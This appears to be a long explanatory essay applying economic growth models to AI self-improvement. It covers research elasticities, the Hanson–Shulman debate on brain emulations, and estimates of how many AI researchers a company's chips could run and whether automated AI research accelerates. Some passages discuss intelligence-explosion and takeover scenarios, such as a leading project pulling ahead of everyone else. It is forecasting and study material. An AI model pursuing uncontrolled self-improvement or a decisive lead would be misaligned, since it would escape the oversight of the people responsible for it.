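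Chips have a surprisingly low β, given how fast the productivity of chip research has fallen. Chip density grew by 35 percent a year while research productivity fell by about 7 percent, so β is roughly 7 ÷ 35, or 0.2. In the whole economy, productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year while research productivity fell by about 5 percent, so β is above 3. With a β of 0.2, doubling chip density at the same pace as before takes about 15 percent more research than the previous doubling did, while doubling the economy's productivity with a β of 3 takes eight times as much. Research productivity fell quickly in chips because companies added researchers quickly and used up ideas faster, not because each advance made the next one much harder.

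These estimates assume that λ is 1. They also come from research done by people, so they are evidence about how hard ideas are to find, but not about how much research AI would supply.

### Three kinds of research staff

The equation gives different results for a fixed human staff, a growing human staff, and software that does the research itself. Suppose β is 0.5.

With a fixed human staff, *R* is constant. Each time technology doubles, its growth rate falls by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the one before. This is the loop in Romer's model with diminishing returns added. Existing ideas still help produce new ones, but not enough to keep the growth rate from falling.

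A growing staff can make up for this. Growth stays steady if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, which happens when:

growth in technology = λ × growth in staff ÷ β

If λ is 0.6 and the staff grows by 10 percent a year, technology eventually grows by about 12 percent a year. It keeps growing at that rate only while the staff keeps growing.

Software can increase research effort without any hiring. The philosopher Toby Ord explains how in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The amount of AI labour is the computing power available, *C*, multiplied by how efficiently the AI uses it, *A*. If AI researchers become twice as efficient, the same computers can do twice as much research. Replacing *R* with *C* × *A* gives:

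dA/dt = (C · A)^λ · A^(1−β) = C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power fixed, progress accelerates only if the exponent on *A* is above 1. This exponent is the total elasticity that Cunningham and colleagues use. The direct effect of past discoveries contributes 1 − β to it and the AI loop contributes λ, so λ must exceed β for progress to accelerate.

In the table, β is 0.5 throughout and the first doubling takes one year.

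| Who does the research | Exponent on *A* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Level of technology after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human staff | 0.5 | 1.41 times | 26 |
| Software, λ = 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.07 times | about 220 |
| Software, λ = 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.93 times | about 65,000 |

When λ is 0.4, progress still slows down with software researchers, but much less than with a fixed human staff. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of software researchers, which speeds up discovery by a factor of 1.32, but ideas also become harder to find, which slows it down by a factor of 1.41. When λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up discovery by a factor of 1.52, which more than offsets the slowdown from harder ideas.

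Even then, the acceleration is gradual. If each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, an infinite series of doublings takes about 15 years. The tenth doubling begins almost seven years after the start and still takes more than six months. By the time a doubling takes only a month, efficiency will have risen about 69 billion-fold. Software may well reach its limits before then, in which case the loop would never produce a sudden jump.

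The more λ exceeds β, the sooner the runaway comes. Yudkowsky imagines chip designers who run on the chips they design, which corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0. If β is instead 0.2, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips, his infinite series of doublings takes about 42 months instead of 36. The rising difficulty of chip research is therefore a weak objection to his example. For AI research, the crucial number is the ratio of λ to β, which several groups have tried to measure.

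### People and software working together

A company switches from human to software researchers gradually. Suppose AI can take over any research task, and a unit of AI labour is as useful as a unit of human labour. If AI supplies 10 percent of research effort, doubling its efficiency raises total effort by only 10 percent. The loop strengthens as AI's share grows, contributing λ times that share to the total elasticity.

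With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the total passes 1 only when AI supplies more than 83 percent of research effort. Below that share, AI speeds up research, but not enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. A company could therefore automate most of its research and still be in the position of a toolmaker whose better tools bring diminishing gains. If λ is 0.4 instead, the total stays below 1 even when AI does all the research.

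This calculation assumes that extra copies of an AI can substitute for a better researcher. Tadepalli objects that, on that assumption, the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If many research tasks are beyond today's AI, extra copies will not help with them. Ord, on the other hand, points out that an AI company can try to make its models more intelligent as well as more efficient, so a calculation based only on efficiency may understate what self-improvement can do.

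The example also assumes that doubling technology doubles the supply of AI labour, but a better training method does not necessarily make the finished model cheaper to run. Tadepalli allows for this with another elasticity, η (eta), the percentage increase in AI research labour from a 1 percent advance in technology. The condition becomes λ × η > β. If η and β are both 0.5, a λ of 0.6 is too low, because λ × η is only 0.3.

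### Infinity is not a forecast

If λ exceeds β, the equation produces infinite efficiency on a particular date. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects this to happen.

One reason to expect the formula to break down before that date is that each round of improvement takes time. An AI company has to find an improvement, train or modify a model, and put it to work before that model can contribute to the next improvement. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time". If it is always three months, there can be only 40 generations in ten years. Each generation could bring a far larger gain than the last, but 40 finite gains cannot add up to infinity. Reaching infinity on a definite date would require the generation time to shrink toward zero.

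Growth can still be extremely fast if the curve never reaches infinity. Ord describes an AI whose growth rate rises with the logarithm of its capability. Raising its capability from 100 to 10,000 would double its growth rate, and so would raising it from 10,000 to 100 million. Its capability would eventually outgrow any exponential curve but never become infinite. The usual equation excludes this case because it assumes the growth rate rises with a power of *A*. The date on which the curve reaches infinity is therefore much less informative than whether growth is accelerating and how long that could last.

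### When the slowest task sets the pace

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) examine what happens when AI can do only some of the work. Gradualists would welcome their premise that AI is the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation, after the spinning jenny, steam engines, electricity and computer chips. But the paper finds that automation can lead to anything from a one-time improvement to infinite growth.

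The effect of self-improvement depends heavily on whether tasks can substitute for one another. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with rapid productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow productivity growth take up a larger share. Farming, for example, is now so productive that it accounts for only a small part of rich economies. Growth therefore increasingly depends on work that is essential but hard to improve. Aghion and colleagues apply this idea to research. A project may need experiments, analysis and judgement, and no amount of analysis can replace a missing experiment.

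Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 essential tasks, with ten people on each. AI then takes over 50 of the tasks and does them almost instantly. The researchers can now put 20 people on each remaining task, so research speeds up. In the model, this speedup happens only once if AI never learns to do anything else. Technology ends up at a higher level than it otherwise would have, but its long-run growth rate doesn't change.

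The result changes if AI keeps learning new tasks. If it takes over half of the remaining tasks every year and the research staff stays the same size, the number of people on each remaining task rises from 10 to 20, 40 and 80. This has much the same effect as doubling the staff every year. In the equation for a growing staff, automation becomes a second source of growth in research effort. Growth can then be permanently faster, but it need not keep accelerating, because the number of people on each remaining task grows at a steady rate.

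Progress can accelerate if advances in AI speed up automation itself. Tadepalli combines this with the earlier condition on efficiency, so AI has to take over human tasks fast enough and also become efficient enough to supply more research labour. Neither can replace the other. If an AI cannot choose experiments, even a million copies of it will have to wait for people to choose them. An AI that can do every task still will not supply much labour if it needs an entire data centre for each one.

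In the extreme case where no task can substitute for another, each doubling of technology would have to reduce the number of tasks that only people can do by about 44 percent if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. The requirement is lower if tasks can partly replace one another. In this model, AI never has to take over the last task, but it has to keep approaching that point quickly enough.

### When machines do all the research

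Aghion and colleagues also consider complete automation. If machines do all the work of producing goods, they can produce more machines. Growth then keeps accelerating as technology improves, but output remains finite at any given time. If machines do all the research, output can become infinite on a definite date. In their example, where λ is 1, output becomes infinite only if β is below 1.

Aghion and colleagues also find a case in which partial automation is enough for runaway growth. It assumes that machines can make up for a shortage of people by doing more of the work they can already do, though with diminishing effect. If half the tasks in both production and research are automated and β is 0.5, growth runs away when doubling the stock of ideas directly raises output by more than about 41 percent. The published proof contained a mistake, which Charles Jones has since marked in his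 copy, crediting Philip Trammell with a correct proof. The example depends heavily on the assumption that machines can compensate for missing people, and Aghion and colleagues consider it more natural to assume that essential tasks hold one another back.

Even with complete automation, an AI will have to search harder for new ideas if the easy ones run out, just as people do. Aghion and colleagues write that AI may solve a problem with the fishermen, but "it would not change what is in the pond." They allow, however, that ideas may seem harder to find partly because each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can contribute. An AI that can take in far more knowledge than a person might avoid that problem, in which case human history would overstate β for AI research.

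Physical limits can also constrain growth. Computers have become roughly 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power plants, whose efficiency is limited by the laws of physics, have improved only modestly. Economic growth has not accelerated over that period. This is good evidence that very rapid progress in one input may do little for the whole economy, but it is weaker evidence about AI research, which uses computing much more intensively than most of the economy does.

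Aghion and colleagues describe one way AI could even slow growth. Suppose an invention needs a first step that AI can do and a second that only people can do. If AI makes the first step very fast, new products will quickly replace old ones, and each will earn money for only a short time. Companies may then stop paying people to do the second step. AI companies' continued spending on research suggests this is not yet a serious problem for them, but the effect would become stronger as new products replaced old ones faster.

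### Loops that run through several industries

Better hardware and growth in the wider economy can help AI research sustain an acceleration. Better AI can help design better chips, which can run more AI. AI can also raise output elsewhere in the economy, which pays for more computers and more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these connections using several research sectors. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

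Two feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration can sustain it together. Software alone fizzled out with a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.5. Suppose that chip design follows the same equation with the same values, AI does the research in both fields, and both advance at the same pace. When software and chips each become twice as efficient, the supply of AI labour quadruples. That speeds up discovery by a factor of 1.74, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it by a factor of only 1.41. Each doubling therefore takes 0.81 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the whole series of doublings takes a little over five years.

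This is a mathematical version of Hanson's circle of lathes, bearings and motors. If many weak connections can add up to a strong loop, an acceleration is possible even if AI research alone falls short of the threshold. Measurements of software progress alone could then miss part of the feedback.

In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assumed that AI had fully automated software research but only 5 percent of the research in other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years. The simulation assumes the hardest part, because no company has yet fully automated its software research. They also found that bottlenecks did not prevent the explosion if AI took over tasks fast enough, which agrees with Tadepalli's condition. The speed of automation still has to be measured.

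Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds, based on judgement, that each of three loops would sustain an acceleration, assuming AI has automated AI research. The odds are about 50 percent for better software alone, about 65 percent for better chip technology and about 80 percent for producing more chips. The two hardware loops have better odds but involve building physical equipment, so each cycle would probably take longer.

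In their review of growth models, the economists Trammell and Korinek also found that growth can depend more on making things than on inventing them. In these models, machines that fully automate production would dramatically raise the growth rate because they could make more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it. This matters to gradualists such as Karpathy, who look for the effects of AI in economic growth, because AI research could accelerate sharply without growth rising much until more factories and robots were built.

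### Where the toolmaking analogy breaks

The gradualist analogy holds for the A^(1−β) term, which describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Toolmakers, chip designers and AI researchers all build on earlier work, and they all tend to use up the easiest improvements first. Gradualists therefore have good reason to expect diminishing returns in AI research, and replacing human researchers with AI does not remove those diminishing returns.

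The analogy does not hold for *R*, the research effort. A better lathe does not produce more lathe designers, and at most helps existing designers work a little faster. If doubling a lathe's performance makes its designers 5 percent more productive, the elasticity of research effort with respect to technology is about 0.07. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, this elasticity would have to be above 0.83 for progress to accelerate. It is 1 for a fully automated AI laboratory whose models become cheaper to run as fast as the technology improves.

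Toolmaking and automated AI research can therefore follow the same equation and still have opposite outcomes. Yudkowsky is right that improving the researchers can change the result, but growth theory does not support his expectation that it will. If λ is below β, progress slows over time even if researchers can increase their own numbers at no cost.

Research effort has depended on technology before. In Kremer's model, better technology supports a larger population, which produces more ideas and so improves technology further. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) compares AI with the past century of automation but acknowledges a case that AI is different, because automating intelligence arguably has broader effects than electricity or semiconductors did.

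Growth theory also separates two gradualist claims that are easy to confuse: that the loop is too weak to accelerate progress, and that the gains will spread beyond one project. A low λ or a high β would support the first claim but not the second, because *A* and *R* can describe a single company or an entire industry. To apply the equation to one company, economists would need to know how much of its research depends on discoveries made elsewhere and how quickly its own discoveries reach competitors.

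## Researchers that can be copied

A toolmaker that wants to double its research staff has to find people who have spent about 20 years in education, and usually has to hire them away from another employer. An AI company whose model can do research needs only enough chips to run more copies of it. Research effort can therefore grow along with the technology in AI, but not in toolmaking.

Copying also changes the cost of education. Every human researcher has to learn calculus separately, but an AI company trains a model once and every copy starts with what it learned. If a training run cost $1 billion, for example, the training cost per researcher would be $1 million with 1,000 copies and $1,000 with a million copies. The only other expense for each copy is the computing power it uses.

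The supply of AI researchers can therefore grow much faster than the supply of human researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the human supply grows by no more than 4 percent a year, which would double it in about 18 years. A single industry can hire faster than that, as AI companies have, but only by drawing people from other work. The inference compute that AI researchers would run on was growing 2.5-fold a year. A November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts one year's growth in the capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold.

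### Hanson's uploads

Gradualists saw this early. In *If Uploads Come First*, written fourteen years before his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson (1994) imagined that people would learn to scan a brain and run it as software before they understood intelligence well enough to program it. He called the result an upload. Programmers can move an old program to a new computer without knowing how it works, and Hanson thought the same might be possible with a mind.

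He expected a population explosion to follow. A copy of an adult would be ready to work at once, without needing a childhood or training. The number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could build computers for them, if someone was willing to pay.

Hanson gave the example of an uploaded contract lawyer, who might agree to be copied if the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living, even if it had to borrow the money for its own computer. Most uploads might refuse, but copies of a few willing ones could fill the market. A large fraction of all contract lawyers could then be copies of one person. Wages for contract lawyers would soon fall to about the lowest that any of these uploads would accept, though total wealth would still rise.

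Hanson also thought that copies of one mind could be at a disadvantage in creative work because they tend to think alike. In research, which is creative work, a million copies of one AI model could all overlook the same idea. Hall's argument that science needs the occasional maverick supports this concern.

Uploads could also think faster than people. In one of Hanson's calculations, an upload with a body 7 millimetres tall could move and think about 260 times as fast as an ordinary person. But computers would seem slower to such an upload, and therefore less useful.

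### Shulman's reply

Hanson returned to the subject in "Emulations Go Foom", a post from the 2008 debate. He expected dozens of groups to try to build a brain emulation once a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The first group to succeed would probably lead by no more than about a year. It would then make its emulations cheaper to run, with large gains at first and mostly small ones later. Once emulations cost much less than human workers, some project would start selling them even if sales made leaks more likely, because the revenue would be irresistible. The whole world economy would speed up, but Hanson found it hard to see how the leader could get far enough ahead to take over the world.

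Carl Shulman replied the same day in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, arguing that the leading project would stop needing other people just when Hanson expected it to start selling. If an emulated engineer costs less to run than it can earn, it is also cheaper than hiring another engineer or cooperating with a competitor. Hardware, rather than the supply of experts, would then limit progress. A government could give the project a large share of the country's computers, and many millions of copies could take over work on which a few thousand people had already been making good progress.

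Shulman described this with a simple model:

ds/dt = h · e

- *s* is the stock of knowledge, in years of research done on improving emulations.
- *h* is the amount of hardware.
- *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which depends on *s*.

The number of researchers is *h* × *e*, the same product of hardware and efficiency that Ord uses. Shulman wrote that if growth were steady at one level of hardware, ten times as much hardware would bring "an immediate explosion".

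His equation supports a slightly weaker claim. With ten times the hardware, everything happens ten times as fast, so a doubling of knowledge that would have taken a year takes about five weeks. But a loop that was going to fizzle out still does, only sooner, because extra hardware doesn't change how quickly improvements get harder to find. Shulman therefore gives a good reason to expect a sudden jump when a project gets a lot of hardware, but a weaker reason to expect the acceleration to continue.

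They also disagreed about whether copies would work together. Shulman thought a project could copy a few carefully chosen people and get a huge workforce with the same aims. Hanson doubted that the copies would be so loyal, and asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight. Hanson saw emulation as one more technology that displaces competitors by costing less.

Yudkowsky thought Shulman had made most of the necessary points, but he did not count Hanson's scenario as an intelligence explosion. He called it "more of the same but faster" because emulations would be ordinary people running on different material. Copying researchers and improving them are separate advantages. Shulman's argument depends only on copying researchers and finding cheaper ways to run the copies, so a project could gain a great deal of research effort even if no researcher ever became more intelligent.

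### How many researchers a company's chips could run

Hanson and Shulman wrote about machines that nobody had built. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make a rough estimate for today's AI companies by counting tokens, the words and parts of words that language models process.

- One leading company's chips can handle about 10 trillion tokens a day.
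- An AI would need about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's work for a day.
- 10 trillion ÷ 500,000 = 20 million researchers.

They give a range of 2 million to 200 million. Even the low end far exceeds the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ. But the calculation applies only once an AI can match a top human researcher at about the cost of running today's models, and no current model is that good. A company would also have to divide its chips between research and paying customers. If it used a tenth of this capacity for research, it would have 2 million AI researchers.

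If the computing power needed to run an AI researcher fell to a tenth, the same chips could run 200 million researchers instead of 20 million, without anyone building a data centre. Or the company could keep its 20 million researchers and free 90 percent of the chips for experiments.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the lowest cost of using AI to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that no comparable technology, including DNA sequencing and lithium batteries, had ever become cheaper so quickly. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, cites an example from Epoch AI. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents a question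 to score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did about as well for 0.04 cents a question.

At 13-fold a year, the price of using AI falls tenfold in about 11 months. Better algorithms are only one cause, because the price also falls when chips get cheaper or sellers accept smaller profits. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) separates some of these causes. According to Tadepalli, it attributes about a 1.3-fold fall each year to cheaper hardware and, at least for models that anyone can download, about a threefold fall to better algorithms.

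If a company's stock of chips is fixed, the threefold figure is the better guide to how many more researchers it could run, since cheaper chips help only a company that buys more of them. At that rate, a tenfold fall would take about two years. The estimate comes from a small set of models over a short period. Its 90 percent interval runs from about 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year, so the same fall could take from a little over a year to more than five years. Science questions are also much easier to check than research, and the cost of good research may be falling at a different rate.

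Even at the slower rate, threefold a year, the number of AI researchers running on the same chips would grow 100-fold in a little over four years. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

### More copies or faster ones

A company can use its chips to run many AI researchers or, up to a point, fewer researchers that each think faster. Speed is often more useful. If a problem has ten steps and each depends on the one before, ten researchers can't finish it much sooner than one can, but a single researcher who works ten times as fast can finish in a tenth of the time, as long as it doesn't have to wait for experiments.

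Shulman's equation leaves out this difference. It treats a million researchers working for one year as equal to one researcher working for a million years. Economists' growth equation accounts for duplicated work through the elasticity λ. If λ is 0.6, ten times as many researchers make discoveries only about four times as fast.

The loss becomes very large with millions of copies. Suppose a company replaces 2,000 people with 20 million equally good AI researchers, a 10,000-fold increase. Discovery speeds up about 250-fold if λ is 0.6, but only about 16-fold if it is 0.3. Either speedup would transform AI research. Both figures assume that λ stays the same however large the workforce gets, which is a guess, because nobody has ever run a research team of 20 million.

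A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that progress may reach a ceiling even with millions of virtual researchers. Someone has to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Copies may find this easier than people do because they all start with the same knowledge, but that similarity could also lead them to try the same ideas.

### Whether quantity can replace quality

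The number of copies doesn't measure how good they are at research. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, but this is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models. If a model can't work out why an experiment failed, running 20 million copies of it may only produce more wrong explanations.

Some estimates of AI labour avoid the problem by treating a better model as more workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI labour grows 25-fold a year. It multiplies 2.5-fold growth in inference compute by 10-fold growth in effective training compute, which combines more computing power with better training methods. More inference compute allows more copies to run, but more effective training compute mostly makes each copy better, and the dispute is over how many extra workers that improvement is worth.

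Cunningham and colleagues model AI labour as C^γ · K, where *C* is capability, *K* is the inference compute that runs the AI researchers, and γ (gamma) sets the exchange rate between capability and number of copies. If γ is 1, doubling capability adds as much AI labour as doubling the number of copies. If γ is 3, it adds as much as having eight times as many copies. Nobody has measured γ. However high it is, the formula still implies that enough copies of a weak model can replace a strong one, which is the assumption that Tadepalli rejects.

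Extra computing power can also improve the work of a single AI researcher by giving it more time to think. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in experimental research, compared Claude Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort. In a fourth version, the model had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its results improved as it used more tokens. This is good evidence that more computing power can improve the quality of research as well as increase the quantity. But the test compared one model with itself, so it doesn't show that a weak model could match a strong one by thinking for longer.

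### Two ceilings on AI research

Tadepalli's own model, in the October 2026 paper on efficiency and capability, divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on them with a given amount of inference compute, which is the compute used to run AI rather than train it.

A fixed supply of computing power limits how much AI can add to research. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. Even if AI learns to do every task, research can at most double, because the company has the labour of only 2,000 researchers. As AI learns more tasks, the same computing power has to be divided among them.

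The other ceiling comes from the tasks that only people can do. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and no task can make up for another, research goes at most ten times as fast as it did with people alone, even with unlimited chips. If tasks can partly replace one another, the ceiling rises to about 370 times at the degree of substitution Tadepalli prefers. That degree comes from models of the wider economy, because nobody has estimated it for AI research.

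Progress can keep accelerating for long only if both ceilings keep rising fast enough. Tadepalli measures this by how many times each ceiling doubles when the total research done doubles. If that number is above 1, the gain from each doubling of research more than offsets the extra research needed for the next.

| | Efficiency | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| 95 percent interval | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
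| Share of simulations above 1 | 56% | 85% |

The efficiency figure is a ratio of two growth rates. Each year, AI became about 2.5 times as efficient and the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold, so efficiency doubled slightly more often than the research staff did.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that an AI succeeds on in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. He attributes a little under half of the growth in the time horizon to better software and the rest to more training compute, which would not grow in a loop that ran on software alone.

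The figure of 3.45 depends heavily on which tasks the calculation includes and how it combines them. Tadepalli estimates how much work lies in long tasks from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, but research projects can last for months. If the calculation includes every task longer than one hour, the capability figure falls to just under 1.4. It falls by about as much if no task can make up for another. Both changes together lower it to about 0.5, well below the threshold.

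Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with a different combination of plausible inputs. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of them. In 37 percent, capability rose fast enough for this but efficiency did not. The reverse happened in 7 percent, and neither rose fast enough in the other 7 percent. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

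Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. The objection that many weak researchers don't make a strong one is correct in Tadepalli's model, but AI is more likely to run short of copies than of ability.

The rate at which AI becomes more efficient matters more than all the other inputs combined. Progress never kept accelerating in the fifth of simulations where this rate was slowest, but it did in 85 percent of the fifth where the rate was fastest. Tadepalli averaged four estimates of the rate, which range from about 9 percent a year, giving an efficiency figure of about 0.1, to more than threefold, giving about 1.4. If all of Epoch AI's 13-fold fall in price came from greater efficiency, the figure would be about 3, but some of the fall comes from cheaper chips and from companies spending more on training so that their models cost less to run.

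The model leaves out some ways AI could do better than these figures. If an AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count that only as greater efficiency at an existing task. It also assumes that people always do a few of the tasks, so it can't describe a laboratory with no human researchers.

Its largest omission, experimental compute, works in the other direction. In the past, AI companies increased both their staff and their experiments, so some of the progress Tadepalli attributes to extra researchers may have come from extra experiments. If research effort includes both, it grew about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and the efficiency figure falls from 1.07 to 0.8. An AI company that added millions of copies without adding experiments could then expect its progress to slow.

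## How much progress each unit of AI research buys

Whether AI research can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of computers depends largely on the returns to research, meaning how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, and each doubling of efficiency also doubles the supply of AI researchers, progress speeds up when returns are above 1 and slows down when they are below 1. Tadepalli's main estimate is 1.07, just above 1. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 to 3.5.

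### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest way to estimate returns is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency quadruples while research effort doubles, efficiency has doubled twice for one doubling of effort, so returns are 2.

When efficiency grows at a steady rate, growth in research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort then equals λ ÷ β, the ratio that determines whether automated research accelerates. Economists can calculate this ratio from data on human research, before any AI does research alone.

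However, the ratio is too high if growth is slowing and too low if growth is speeding up. Suppose a young field doubles its efficiency in a year while its staff grows by 1 percent. The ratio would be about 70, but only because the field still had easy improvements left.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found a real example in Stockfish, a free chess program. Between 2013 and 2024, its efficiency, measured by how little computing it needed to play equally well, grew by 55 percent a year, while the number of tests its developers ran each day grew by 23 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues then fitted the growth equation to 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency, allowing for sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network. The fitted returns were only about 0.8.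 If that is right, testing that grows by 23 percent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year, so Stockfish was improving much faster than it could have continued to.

### Returns in five kinds of software

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement from earlier studies. They measured research effort by counting the people who published papers on each subject. With so little data, they started with a wide range of possible returns, 0.03 to 37, and calculated how far the evidence narrowed it.

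| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Returns to research | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems), 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits), 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
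| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | about 1.5 years | 0.8 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |

Four of the five central estimates in the table are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1. Fast progress does not necessarily mean high returns. Computer vision improved about eight times as fast as linear programming, but its research community also grew much faster, so the returns were similar.

The results depend heavily on who is counted as contributing to a field. Suppose efficiency in a young field doubles every year. If the number of specialists also doubles every year, counting only them gives returns of 1. But if many of the useful ideas came from a wider community that doubled only every two years, returns would be 2. Erdil and colleagues had too few measurements to test which count was right.

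Erdil and colleagues also examined the figures that Bloom and colleagues had used for the whole US economy, which cover 67 years and imply returns of about 0.25. Research effort and productivity rose together so closely that, for estimating λ and β separately, the 67 years gave only about as much information as three independent measurements. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that this measure of research effort had no effect on productivity. Hardly anyone thinks research is useless, so the more likely explanation is that research spending divided by wages measures research effort poorly. The link is clearer for Stockfish. If testing had no effect on progress, a link that strong would have had only an estimated 0.4 percent chance of appearing. But people may also have run more tests when progress looked promising.

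### From image recognition to automated research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave the most weight to the estimate for computer vision, because that field is closest to today's leading AI. That estimate leaves out the improvements developers make after the main training run, such as better tools and instructions, and the new abilities that better methods produce in addition to savings in computing power. Eth and Davidson thought including each of these might double the returns, which gave them a range of about 1 to 4.

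As with Tadepalli's estimate, some of this progress may have come from extra experiments, because computing power was growing quickly. Eth and Davidson lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware. They concluded that sustained acceleration was "at least decently likely", but that nobody could be confident either way.

Their calculations also show that progress would still be fast at first with returns below 1. Suppose AI takes over the research and the software's first doubling takes a month. With returns of 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but the first five still take less than a year in total and make the software about 30 times as good. With returns of 3, each doubling takes 37 percent less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would take less than three months in total.

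High returns also occur outside AI. Davidson had earlier estimated returns of about 7 for computer hardware, meaning that the cost of computing halved seven times each time cumulative research spending doubled. Eth and Davidson think this figure may be somewhat too high, but it is far above most estimates for software. Gradualists can therefore accept returns well above 1 as normal for a successful technology, since such returns lead to a runaway only if the technology also does the research that improves it.

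In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) replaced the broad range with a series of explicit adjustments.

| Step | Returns |
|---|---|
| Start from the estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Raise it because a better model is worth more than extra copies of the old one | 2.8 |
| Raise it for improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
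| Lower it because compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Lower it because researchers no longer get larger computers on which to try new kinds of algorithm | 1.7 |
| Lower it because developers will have used up some of the possible improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

The second row depends on an estimate of how many extra copies a better model is worth. A company that makes training twice as efficient can train a better model for the same cost. Davidson and Houlden used small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity to estimate that the better model is as useful as four times as many copies of the old one, or two doublings instead of one.

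Some of the later adjustments are also based on evidence. The fall from 3 to 1.7, for example, comes from an OpenAI study of image recognition that held performance fixed. It found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, compared with nine months in Epoch AI's study. But the adjustments are large compared with the gap between Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2 and the threshold of 1. If a better model were worth no more than the equivalent number of extra copies, the same calculation would give about 0.6. If larger computers had not opened up new kinds of algorithm, it would give about 2.1. Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so their central estimate is weak evidence that returns are above the threshold.

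### How much progress could fit into a year

Returns to AI research determine whether progress speeds up, but not how fast it starts or how long it can continue. Davidson and Houlden simulated a company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its computing power stays fixed. The result depends largely on returns and two other inputs.

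Davidson and Houlden estimate how much faster software would improve as soon as AI takes over AI research. Five AI researchers interviewed for an earlier study gave answers from 2 to 20 times for AI progress as a whole, typically 5. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of AI progress, so the typical answer implies software progress 10 times as fast. A simple growth model gave 15. They chose a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

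The other is how much better software can get before it reaches its limits. They assumed that training the AI would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years of learning, which leaves at least that much room for improvement. They then guessed how far human learning itself is from the best possible. People spend only part of their time studying what they need for their work, for instance, and have to pass on what they know through language. Altogether, they allowed for software to become between a million and 10 million billion times as efficient, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. This is the most speculative of the three inputs.

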